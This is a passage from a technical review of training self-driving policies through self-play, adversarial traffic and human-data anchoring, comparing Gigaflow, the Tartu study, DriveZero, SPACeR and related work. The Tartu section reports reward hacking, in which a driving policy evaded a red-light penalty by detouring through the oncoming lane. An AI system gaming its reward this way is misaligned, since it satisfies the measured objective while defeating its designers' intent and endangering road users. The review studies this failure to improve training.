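$$Q_{\text{driver}}-0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_{\text{driver}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_{\text{adversary}}+0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_{\text{adversary}})$$

so the driver avoids actions with uncertain consequences and the adversary seeks them. Unlike CVaR, variance also counts against an action when the disagreement is about how *good* the outcome will be.

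The table shows the average reward lost to catastrophes per episode, where zero is best. A stuck car counts as a catastrophe, so a driver cannot score well by standing still.

| Training | No disturbance | Random disturbances | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random disturbances and risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
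| Adversary and risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In tests against the adversary, the risk term made a large difference to drivers that had trained with an adversary but almost none to drivers that had trained only with random disturbances. This fits the argument that risk aversion is of little use without dangerous experience to learn from. However, the figures are each method's best scores, so they may overstate how well every method performs. An adversary that takes control of the steering is also a poor substitute for other traffic.

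None of the driving studies described here compares CVaR training with training against learned adversarial vehicles. A fair comparison would train four drivers, with either the average or CVaR as the objective and either ordinary or adversarial traffic, and test all of them in both kinds of traffic. The value of β would probably have to differ between ordinary and adversarial traffic, because CVaR adds to the pessimism that the adversary already introduces. Against the KL adversary at temperature 10, the driver in the left turn faces the crash in 35% of episodes. The worst 10% of all episodes are therefore crashes, and a CVaR driver trained on them would in effect be training for the worst case.

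## Self-play at scale without a designated adversary

Training can produce dangerous encounters without rewarding any car for causing them. In *self-play*, copies of the driver control many or all of the vehicles, and each copy heads for its own destination. When two copies reach a narrowing road together, each benefits from going first, so they compete even though a crash would be bad for both. Because the copies share one network, updating the driver also changes the traffic.

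### How a merge becomes a contest

Suppose two lanes narrow to one and two cars arrive side by side. Each must commit to going or yielding before it can tell what the other will do. The returns are invented, with the left car's first:

| | Right car goes | Right car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Left car goes | −35, −35 (crash) | 10, 5 |
| Left car yields | 5, 10 | 0, 0 (both wait) |

A crash is the worst outcome for both cars, whereas in a zero-sum version it would be the best outcome for the car on the right. The game has *mixed motives* because both cars benefit from avoiding crashes and not getting stuck, but their interests conflict over who goes first. According to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), most successes of self-play have been in variants of zero-sum games, whereas driving involves many agents and is probably general-sum.

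*TerraZero* (2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum, in which better drivers make for better traffic and therefore harder interactions. This is clearly true of Go, where a stronger opponent is harder to beat, but less clear in traffic, because a more competent driver also leaves other cars more room and corrects for their mistakes. Self-play should therefore remain difficult where cars compete for the same space, but other kinds of danger may fade as the drivers improve.

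### Which equilibrium guarantees disappear

The merge has three Nash equilibria. In two, one car always goes and the other always yields. In the third, each car goes 20% of the time, so both wait in 64% of encounters and they crash in 4%, and each car's average return is 1.

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the driver the same value. Here the left car gets 10, 5 or 1 depending on the equilibrium, so there is no single value against which to measure exploitability.

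Equilibrium strategies also stop being interchangeable. Suppose one company's cars learn to let the left lane go first, while another's learn to let the right lane go first. Each company's cars merge perfectly with one another, but when a left-lane car from the first company meets a right-lane car from the second, both go and they collide.

A zero-sum equilibrium also guarantees the driver at least the value of the game against any opponent. In the merge, a driver that always goes scores 10 against a car that yields and −35 against one that does not. Even the driver that goes 20% of the time averages −3 against a car that always goes. Going 10% of the time would guarantee an average of 1 whatever the other car did, but self-play does not specifically reward a driver for having such a guarantee.

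Averaging past opponents, which solved the motorway game, can fail too. Suppose two identical copies use fictitious play and always have the same history. Each goes whenever the other has gone less than 20% of the time, so they always go together or wait together. Each car's frequency of going approaches the equilibrium's 20%, but its average payoff is −7 instead of 1.

Copies on a road can avoid this because they see different things. If one car is slightly ahead, a shared policy can learn to let it go first. When each car is ahead half the time, both average 7.5. But other conventions would work equally well among copies, and human drivers may use a different one. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximize reward may fail to coordinate safely with people.

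### Gigaflow's simulator and shared policy

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driver in this way without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. The worlds use eight synthetic maps from CARLA, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors to make 128 variants. Each road user starts at a random place and heads for a random destination, sometimes through waypoints, with no scripted encounters.

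A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

One policy controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. The policy and its value network together have only six million parameters. During training, each road user observes the sizes, positions and velocities of up to 20 others, but not their destinations or driving styles. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration. Because all road users share the policy, the simulator can compute their actions in one batch, and each of them supplies experience for training it.

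The cars gradually learned to merge. In one test, a blockage forced several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, summed over all road users, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, they all got through reliably.

As training progressed, however, ordinary driving came to dominate the data. This is the rarity problem that Liu and Feng described, and it suggests that improving the copies does not make every part of the traffic harder. Gigaflow concentrates training on informative steps by discarding the roughly 80% whose outcomes were close to the value network's predictions. This more than doubled training speed and, in a smaller experiment, also produced a better final driver. The filter still cannot add dangers that the simulation never produces.

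### Random reward weights as driving styles

If every copy wanted exactly the same things, the traffic would be unrealistically uniform. Gigaflow therefore gives each road user its own reward weights at the start of an episode and includes them in that road user's observations. The main terms are:

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | +1 | fixed |
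| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | −w | 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit, per step | −w | 0 to 0.1 |

A collision at 10 metres per second loses a driver between 1 and 4 points, depending on its collision weight. A driver with the lowest weight has less reason to avoid crashes, but no setting rewards it for causing one. Other weights vary how strongly a driver prefers to follow its lane, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that a few drivers were willing to drive against traffic. Drivers cannot observe each other's weights, so each has to prepare for several driving styles. After training, engineers can make the same network drive cautiously by changing the reward weights it is given.

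The researchers ran 200 random settings in nuPlan scenes to see which weights changed behaviour most. Preferred position within the lane explained the most variation, followed by how close the driver had to pass to its waypoints. The collision weight was not among the top six. This suggests that much of the variety is in where cars drive rather than how dangerously they drive, though those scenes may have offered few chances to take risks.

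### Benchmark results and their conditions

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. Waymax, the third, is a simulator for recorded Waymo scenes.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier method | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | 94.7 | 88.3 | Rule-based, with scripted hazards |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 | IDM, following lane centres |
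| Waymax | 99.16 | at most 94.3 | IDM, following recorded paths |

These are strong results for a policy that never trained on the benchmarks' recordings or real-world maps. But the paper's claim that the policy drove among human drivers needs qualification. Human recordings supplied the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths of other vehicles, but IDM controlled how those vehicles moved along them. The policy also received lists of objects and detailed maps instead of camera images. The researchers devised their own Waymax score, which combines progress, collisions and departures from the road.

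They also examined the driver's crashes in Waymax, which occurred in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and judged only five to be both avoidable and the driver's fault. They attributed most of the others to IDM vehicles or to scenes that began with the driver already overlapping another road user. These judgments are plausible, though an independent review would make them more convincing.

In a separate test, the policy drove more than three million kilometres, on average, between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison favours Gigaflow because every other vehicle was a copy of the policy with its weights set for safe driving. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to vehicle motion, restored regular traffic lights and let the policy act 15 times a second. Each car perceived other vehicles as 10 centimetres larger on every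 side, which gave it an extra safety margin. The reported distance and driving time imply an average speed of about 20 km/h. In terms of the merge game, the test shows that the copies' conventions work very well among copies, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle a driver with different conventions.

### What went wrong in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to deploy a vehicle in Tartu, Estonia. They used a detailed map of the city and placed 32 policy-controlled vehicles in each 200-metre square, along with parked cars and pedestrians on fixed paths. The driver that did better on most measures was a Transformer network with about a tenth of Gigaflow's parameters, trained on 57 years of driving.

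On the three CARLA route sets, this driver scored 29, 17 and 23, compared with 93, 99 and 92 for Gigaflow. Its collision rates with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's, so most of the gap came from breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. In Waymax, however, it collided more often, in 2.20% of scenes compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

Some red-light violations were *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting a gap in how the reward is defined. The simulator penalized cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the driver learned to go around it through the oncoming lane. Such detours made up 16% of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others occurred because CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the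 light turns red. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights despite an apparently similar reward, and the Tartu researchers could not explain the difference.

The Tartu map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are far more common in the city, so the researchers gave no penalty for failing to stop. In 62% of 117 recorded stop-sign violations, the driver had no other vehicle to yield to. In 24%, it yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it drove on and created a danger. Gigaflow committed few stop-sign violations, but its paper is unclear about whether they were penalized. The main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, while the detailed reward covers only red lights.

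The copies also developed a convention for who goes first that worked among themselves but differed from the traffic code. In 63 scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither changed speed. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. The copies were barely using the road markings, since hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one scenario.

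In CARLA, the driver sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both cars braked, and neither then moved to let the other through. This corresponds to the merge game outcome in which both cars wait. Sisask and colleagues conclude more generally that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

The driver was also inconsistent at crosswalks. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at the roadside. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove across in front.

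The study confirmed that different reward weights produce different driving. In 49% of collisions, at least one car had a collision weight below 0.1, although only 19% of random pairs would include such a car. Part of this excess may come from a training rule that removed cautious cars after a collision but let cars with low weights continue, so they could crash again.

Sisask and colleagues propose larger networks, longer training and more explicit rewards. For rules that are hard to express as a reward, they suggest adding human data, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Larger networks and longer training would probably improve the driver's control of the car, but they would not by themselves give the driver a reason to stop at an empty junction, and a more capable policy might exploit the red-light loophole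 more often.

### From a self-play teacher to a camera-based driver

*Pictura* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's policy depends on information that few if any on-board sensors can supply directly. Self-play from images would avoid this dependence, but it requires rendering a view for every car and running a much larger network billions of times.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) splits training into three stages. First, a small teacher learns through self-play using exact positions and speeds, with randomized reward weights like Gigaflow's. Second, a camera-based student learns from the teacher in a simulator that draws cars as boxes and lanes as strips. Third, the student's perception network adapts to real images while its planning network stays fixed.

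The second stage uses *DAgger*, in which the student drives and the teacher shows what it would have done in each state the student reaches. This teaches the student to recover from its own mistakes, which recordings of good driving rarely cover. In Rowe and colleagues' version, the student controls every car in the scene, so its mistakes also affect the surrounding traffic, and the teacher demonstrates how to deal with that traffic. The training traffic could therefore include lapses that the teacher's own self-play no longer produces, although they would become rarer as the student improved.

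The researchers tested the student in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from real driving scenes. It scored 38.5 overall, against 35.7 for the same network design trained on human trajectories and 38.1 for a version with extra simulated training data. It scored higher than the first of these on medium-difficulty scenes (51.9 against 34.6) but lower on the most extreme scenes (21.6 against 32.5). Self-play can therefore produce a competitive camera-based driver without human trajectories to copy.

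### Self-play compared with training one driver

None of these results shows that self-play itself is responsible, because a driver might learn as much among cars with simpler behavior. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, compares the two approaches. In its standard version, the policy controlled one vehicle in traffic that replayed logged driving or followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In the self-play version, the same policy also controlled up to ten other vehicles in each scene.

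On six nuPlan tests, the standard driver averaged 93.01 and the best self-play driver 93.11. The other three self-play variants averaged between 92.24 and 92.40. This comparison shows no consistent advantage for self-play, but the training conditions differed. The self-play runs used a quarter as many parallel worlds and twice as many updates, so they covered about half as many simulated episodes, though each episode could contain up to 11 cars driven by the policy. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint, and the report gives no spread across random seeds.

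The Xiaomi team attributes the small benefit to the benchmark, whose reactive traffic consists of IDM vehicles. A driver that learned to negotiate with responsive neighbours would have little chance to use that skill there. The team says it uses self-play for real-world deployment because it provides more natural interactions. That is a reasonable motive, but the nuPlan scores do not measure how natural the interactions are or whether they improve real-world driving.

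The standard driver also scored 94.25 on the reactive nuPlan test, where Gigaflow scored 93.80. Unlike Gigaflow, however, it had trained on nuPlan scenes with IDM traffic, so the test conditions were familiar. The comparison shows that a driver can score high on nuPlan without self-play, but it does not show that self-play is useless on real roads.

### Behaviour that no competent copy would show

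Self-play reliably produces only behaviour that some copy's reward encourages. A copy with a low penalty for running red lights may run one to save time, but its reward gives it no similar reason to fall asleep, look at a phone or stop on a clear road. Unskilled copies make comparable mistakes early in training, but the driver can't yet respond well to them and may later forget what it learned. Keeping older versions of the driver in the traffic would preserve some of these mistakes.

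Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found they had to add lapses by hand. Up to 5% of Gigaflow's agents occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The affected agents receive no signal that they are impaired, so their earlier behaviour gives no warning. Training excludes their experience, so the policy does not learn to drive as they do.

DriveZero's simulator similarly makes some vehicles ahead of the driver brake until they stop. DriveZero's best self-play variant trained without this braking, random noise in vehicle motion, or gaps in the observed history. Adding all three lowered the average score from 93.11 to 92.29. Because they were added together and the benchmark's IDM traffic gives little reward for handling unexplained stops, the drop does not show that sudden braking is poor preparation for real roads.

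Pedestrians are another weak point. Gigaflow models them as small road users that move by the same equations as cars, and 20% of its recorded CARLA infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to traffic. *SHRED* (2026) instead gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate movement models, rewards and goals. This should produce more varied encounters, but pedestrians that have learned to avoid being hit still have no incentive to run into the road without looking.

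Gigaflow also lacks deliberate attacks, since even its most reckless driver loses points for crashing. Engineers can add only the lapses and attacks they think of, whereas a learned adversary searches for others. Asymmetric self-play also searches for them, but penalizes attacks that the teacher itself cannot survive.

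## Tying learned traffic to human driving

Self-play can produce cars that invent their own rules for who goes first, much as adversarial training can produce attacks that no person would make. In both cases, the reward covers arrivals, crashes and a few penalties, and very different ways of driving can earn the same total. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, give the example of which side of the road to drive on. Cars that train only with copies of themselves have no reason to prefer the left or the right. They may also drive closer together than human reaction times would allow, because every other car reacts as they do.

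Discounting, which made waiting less rewarding in the left turn, also encourages haste, whereas most people only want to arrive on time. Cornelisse and colleagues rewarded self-play cars for reaching a goal, and the cars took 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for cars tied to human data.

Physical limits do not remove these habits. Both groups of cars obeyed the same limits, including a maximum of 8 m/s² for acceleration and braking. The limits stop a car from sliding sideways but allow it to brake at 8 m/s² at every junction, which human drivers don't do.

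ADV-0's attacks also show that a physically feasible manoeuvre is not necessarily one a human is likely to make. According to *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the attacks were less likely under the traffic prior than CAT's, but their penalty for physically unrealistic motion was comparable. The paper describes them as rare but plausible. The penalty supports only physical plausibility, and the low likelihood could mean either a rare human manoeuvre or one that no human would make.

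### Anchoring trajectories or single actions

*Anchoring* means penalizing learned traffic for departing from a model of human driving. CAT and ADV-0 judge a whole trajectory at once, and so does *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), which uses a diffusion model. Such a model turns random noise into traffic through many small corrections. The adversary adds a push u to each correction, and the cost of its pushes equals a KL divergence:

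$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|g(t)^{-1}u_t\big\|^2\,dt\right]$$

Here p₀ is the original model, p_u is the model with the pushes, and g(t) is the noise level at stage t. The adversary can therefore balance danger against realism by choosing when and how hard to push. The divergence is measured over the whole path from noise to finished traffic, so the divergence between the two models' distributions of finished trajectories is at most this amount.

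Action-level anchoring uses a model that imitates people's next actions. At every step, training compares the policy's action probabilities with the imitation model's in the same situation. This suits traffic that reacts, because training makes the comparison in whatever situations the cars reach.

Small departures add up, however. If every action in an eight-second drive is 10% less likely under the human model than under the policy, the 80 actions together are about 4,600 times less likely. An imitation model without memory can also miss behaviour that is strange only as a sequence. The one used by Cornelisse and colleagues receives only the current situation, so its predictions are the same whether a car has been waiting for one second or eight.

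### Human-regularized PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky built their method on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They first trained a network h to imitate human actions and froze it. They then trained a self-play policy π to minimize

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,\pi)$$

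where λ sets the strength of the anchor. The human data came from 200 Waymo scenes, or about 30 minutes of driving. The researchers used only the recording vehicle's trajectory because its position data was cleaner. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the simulator removed cars that crashed or left the road. Any preference about how to drive therefore had to come mainly from the anchor.

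They tested values of λ from 0.001 to 0.2 and chose 0.06. In 10,000 unseen scenes, the results were:

| Policy | Crash rate, self-play | Crash rate, log replay | Reached goal, log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with the anchor | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

When the policies drove among recorded humans instead of copies of themselves, their crash rate rose by 18 percentage points without the anchor and 8 with it. The imitation network crashed about as often as the anchored policy in log replay but reached far fewer goals. The anchor's benefit in self-play is less certain, because in a smaller check with ten random seeds and 50 scenes, the anchored policies crashed more often than the unanchored ones (5.0% against 3.3%).

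A small penalty can probably have a large effect because the competing conventions earn about the same reward. If the copies do equally well driving on the left or on the right, even a slight penalty on one side is enough to make them choose the other. A stronger anchor also makes the trained cars reproduce the flaws in its data. When the actions that the researchers inferred from the recordings were replayed, 9% of the recording vehicles left the road, and the trained cars left the road more often as λ rose.

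### Why the direction of the KL divergence matters

The order of h and π in the penalty determines which departures from human driving are expensive. Suppose people at a junction wait 80% of the time and go 20% of the time, while the policy waits 99% of the time. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,\pi)=0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.99}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.01}\approx 0.43$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,h)=0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.8}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.2}\approx 0.18$$

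The divergence from human to policy gives a larger penalty when the policy almost never chooses "go". If the policy never chose it, that divergence would be infinite, while the divergence from policy to human would be only 0.22.

The order of the two divergences reverses when the policy often takes an action that people rarely take. Suppose people swerve 0.1% of the time and the policy swerves 20% of the time, with its other actions in the same relative proportions as people's. The divergence from human to policy is 0.22, and from policy to human it is 0.88. Penalizing the human-to-policy divergence therefore mainly preserves variety, while penalizing the policy-to-human divergence mainly suppresses behaviour that people hardly ever show.

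An adversary can specialize only if the penalty uses the second direction. In the three-outcome left turn, an adversary that always cuts the corner has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, to the prior. The divergence from the prior to the adversary would be infinite, because the adversary never makes a normal approach. ADV-0 and *Evaluation as Evolution* both penalize the divergence from the adversary to the prior, which lets the adversary concentrate on a few attacks as long as the prior contains them.

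### How researchers score realism

Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured realism by how far their cars strayed from recorded human positions. The anchor reduced this error from 1.32 to 0.54, with only a 1% drop in the share of goals reached. As printed, the formula takes the square root of the summed squared errors and then divides by the number of steps, so these figures are not average distances in metres. A constant error of 5 metres over 80 steps would score 0.56.

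Later work mostly uses the score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), which compares distributions. The simulator runs each scene 32 times and records features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and position on the road. The score then depends on how probable the recorded human values are under the simulated distribution:

$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$$

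for one feature over N steps, where p_t is the probability of the recorded value at step t. If p_t is 0.5 at half the steps and 0.125 at the other half, the score is 0.25. The overall score combines all the features.

A high score does not guarantee good driving. *SPACeR* describes a scene in which the recorded car turned into a parking lot. The simulated car went straight on and stayed on the road, but got a low map-following score. In other scenes, sensor noise made recorded cars appear to collide, so simulated cars that also collided scored higher.

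### A stronger reference model

SPACeR takes its human probabilities from CAT-K, a traffic model unrelated to the adversarial method CAT. CAT-K was trained on about 500,000 Waymo scenes, compared with 200 for the 2024 imitation network. CAT-K also receives the positions and past movements of all road users, while each self-play car receives only a local view of the present. SPACeR adds a reward of α log h(a|s) for each action and a penalty on KL(π‖h), which is the reverse of the KL direction used in human-regularized PPO.

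The two additions overlap, because

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,h)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log h(a\mid s)]+H(\pi)$$

where H is the *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are. The likelihood reward covers only the first term on the right. At the junction where people wait 80% of the time, a policy that always waits earns ln 0.8, or −0.22 per step, while one that copies the human mixture earns −0.50. The likelihood reward on its own thus favours a policy that drops the less common human action.

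The experimental results match this calculation. Training with the likelihood reward alone reduced entropy and gave a realism of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the task reward. The KL penalty raised realism to 0.73. Removing the reward for reaching a goal raised it to 0.74, and adding the likelihood reward back did not improve it further.

In the main comparison, SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for unanchored self-play and 0.716 for human-regularized PPO. CAT-K scored higher, at 0.766, but it collided in 6% of cases, more often than SPACeR. For pedestrians and cyclists, SPACeR scored 0.729 and unanchored self-play 0.648.

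SPACeR's advantage over human-regularized PPO is weak evidence about the effect of the divergence's direction, because the two methods also used different reference models. *SPACeR* tried both directions for the older method and reported the better one, and the choice did not change its main conclusions. The reference model's own realism doesn't seem decisive either, because a SPACeR policy trained with a small reference model that scored 0.64 still scored 0.73. Access to the whole scene and its history may matter more.

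### How much human data an anchor needs

In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues returned to the direction of KL divergence used in 2024, KL(h‖π), with a fixed weight of 0.075. They trained their policies for 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, compared with 140 million steps in 2024. They varied the amount of human data from 10 minutes to 30 hours and tested the policies against log replay in 10,000 unseen scenes. A crash is *at-fault* if the car moves toward a vehicle in front of it.

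| Human data | At-fault crashes | All crashes | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data reduced at-fault crashes by two-thirds, but the cars left the road about twice as often, so the share that reached their goals safely hardly changed. A version of SMART trained on the full Waymo training set (52 days of driving) had an at-fault crash rate of 1.6% and reached its goal safely in 65.4% of scenes.

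The remaining crashes were also milder. The share in which speed changed by more than 15 mph, where serious injury becomes more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. These percentages match 20 of 86 crashes and 1 of 51, but the paper lists 213 and 62 crashes, so the exact improvement is uncertain.

Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. SMART scored higher, at 0.755, though it did worse on crashes and goals. These scores are not directly comparable with SPACeR's, which cover only vehicles and come from a different sample of scenes.

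The method also used more recorded traffic than "thirty minutes" suggests. Its maps, starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 Waymo scenes. This information is easier to collect than demonstrations of good driving, but it still reflects where people drove. When training used only ten scenes, the anchored policy's at-fault crash rate was 14%.

Log replay is also an imperfect test of compatibility with people. Policies trained against log replay had an even lower at-fault crash rate in that test, 0.2–0.3%, but did worse than self-play policies when copies of the same policy controlled all the cars. A policy may therefore score well in log replay partly because it has learned to drive among cars that never react.

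### Attacks through mistaken social expectations

Human data is not the only way to restrain traffic. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*, give each car a *social value orientation*, an angle c that sets how much it cares about others:

$$R_i^{c}=\cos(c)\,R_i+\sin(c)\,\bar{R}_{\text{others}}$$

R_i is the car's own reward, and the second reward is the average for the other cars. At 0° a car counts only its own reward, at 45° it weights the two rewards equally, and at 90° it counts only the others' reward. In the earlier merge game, the car that went first got 10 and the one that yielded got 5, so a car prefers to go first below 45° and to yield above it.

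In the first of two training stages, cars with different angles learn to drive together, and each car receives the true angles of nearby cars. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the network that steers those cars and train a new driver among them. An adversary changes only the angle that the other cars receive for the new driver. For example, it might lead a car to treat a selfish driver as cooperative and cut in. The adversary's reward is zero-sum, but the adversary can act only through cars that learned to drive cooperatively or selfishly and never learned to attack.

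Its attacks were mild. False angles lowered the success rate of drivers trained in ordinary traffic by 1 to 6 percentage points across four road layouts, while traffic in which cars could learn to attack directly lowered it by 21 to 89 points. Yet drivers trained with the false angles had the highest success rates when tested in other traffic, and drivers trained with direct attacks had the lowest.

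The "other traffic" was partly familiar, because one of the four test types used the same frozen network with true angles. The study used no human driving data. Misjudging another driver's intentions is a believable human mistake, but nobody compared the resulting manoeuvres with recorded human driving. Real drivers also do not receive exact angles from nearby cars.

### Rare human behaviour that the anchor excludes

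A tight anchor keeps attacks believable, but it also limits them to behaviour found in the data. A behaviour that occurs in one scene out of 10,000 has a 2% chance of appearing in the 200 scenes that make up 30 minutes of data. In 30 hours, or 12,000 scenes, the chance is 70%. WOSAC scores would barely reflect this difference because they mostly measure common driving, so their lack of improvement beyond 30 minutes of data is weak evidence about rare behaviour.

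Both studies with Cornelisse as first author narrow the data further by imitating only the recording vehicle, which an expert drove in the 2026 study. The anchor therefore does not learn from any distracted or drunk drivers in the surrounding cars.

For actions missing from the data, the penalty depends on the small probability the imitation network assigns them. *SPACeR* had to set a floor of 10⁻²⁰ on these probabilities in one baseline to keep training stable. If the policy always took such an action, KL(π‖h) would be 46 at that floor but only 7 if the network gave the action a probability of one in a thousand. Neither value necessarily reflects how often people take that action.

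But loosening the anchor can make the driving less realistic. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a policy from Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. A larger KL weight made the driving more realistic but less successful, because the policy could not adapt as well to the new roads. A weight of 0.08 gave the best balance. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) similarly found that a larger weight preserved realism but limited how much training could reduce collisions.

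The effect of a given weight depends on the reward, the available actions and the reference model, so the similar best weights in three of these studies (0.06, 0.075 and 0.08) are not a general recommendation. In *SPACeR*, weights above 0.01 made human-regularized PPO unstable, whereas CAT-K's probabilities allowed a weight of 1.

Those weight tests did not include an adversary. Two studies report both how realistic an anchored adversary was and how well drivers performed after training with it. In ADV-0, the adversary's attacks became less likely under the prior. Drivers trained with the evolved adversary earned an average return of 43.5 against it, compared with 39.0 for drivers trained only with its starting version. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, SAGE's attacks were more realistic than CAT's. SAGE's drivers also earned more reward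 in log replay (52.0 versus 46.8) and drove more smoothly.

Neither result shows how closely the adversary should be tied to human driving, since SAGE also differs from CAT in its curriculum and map constraint, and ADV-0's comparison changes whether the adversary learns. Finding out would require training the same adversary at several KL weights and testing the resulting drivers in the same traffic. People would also have to judge the unlikely attacks, because a likelihood score cannot distinguish rare human behaviour from behaviour that is not human.

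Engineers could also add the missing behaviour to the data instead of loosening the anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues have proposed but not tested a further training stage on selected recordings of dangerous human driving in which the other road users do not respond to the driver. Learning ordinary conventions took only about 200 short scenes, but dangerous behaviour is more varied and may require many more.

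## How exploitable the trained driver remains

Even if every attack in training resembled human driving, the driver would have practised only against the attacks its adversary found, whereas exploitability depends on the worst attack the adversary could have used. In the toy left turn, exploitability can be read off a table of four numbers, but measuring it for a neural network in traffic requires searching for the worst attack.

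### Training a fresh adversary against the frozen driver

A proper search has four steps:

1. Freeze the driver's parameters.
2. Train a new adversary that has learned nothing from this driver before.
3. State in advance how much training the adversary gets and how far it may depart from realistic driving.
4. Report how far the driver's return falls, and how much training the adversary needed to lower it that far.

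Ma and colleagues tested their lane-keeping drivers in roughly this way, but such tests are rare for drivers trained against learned traffic.

The result is only a lower bound on exploitability. If ψ̂ is the adversary that training found and Ψ is the set of permitted adversaries, then

$$\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\pi,\psi)\;\le\;J(\pi,\hat\psi)$$

Exploitability is the game's value minus the driver's return against the worst-case adversary, so it is at least the value minus the driver's return against the trained adversary. For example, the toy driver that always waits gets 40 against a poorly trained adversary that has learned only to speed up. This is above the game's value of 30, so the driver looks impossible to exploit. With more training, the adversary would learn to dawdle, which lowers the driver's return to 20 and reveals an exploitability of 10.

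Nobody knows the value of a realistic driving game, so researchers have to report how much the driver's return drops from ordinary traffic or compare several drivers under equal attacks. Both measures depend on how good the attacker is. If the adversary's search finds nearly all of one driver's weaknesses but only half of another's, the comparison may rank the two drivers wrongly. Plotting the driver's return against the adversary's training steps helps, because if the return is still falling when the budget runs out, the search stopped too early.

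Surviving the training adversary is much weaker evidence of robustness. In the motorway game, a driver that has just learned to hold its speed scores +1 against the current adversary, which closes in from behind. A fresh adversary would cut in and reduce the score to −1. The driver's last update trained it to beat one particular adversary, so we would expect even a fragile driver to do well against that adversary.

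A driver's survival against a fresh adversary also proves little if the adversary failed to learn. In the ADV-0 paper's preliminary experiments, an adversary trained from scratch failed to converge, and almost any driver would have survived it. Researchers should check that the attacker can defeat a driver known to be weak, and try several random seeds. Starting from a pretrained traffic model seems reasonable as long as the model has never trained against the driver under test.

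Only a proof could rule out worse attacks. ADV-0's theory includes a guarantee that sounds similar. Provided that the traffic prior matches real traffic, the driver's return there can fall below its return against the training adversary by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$
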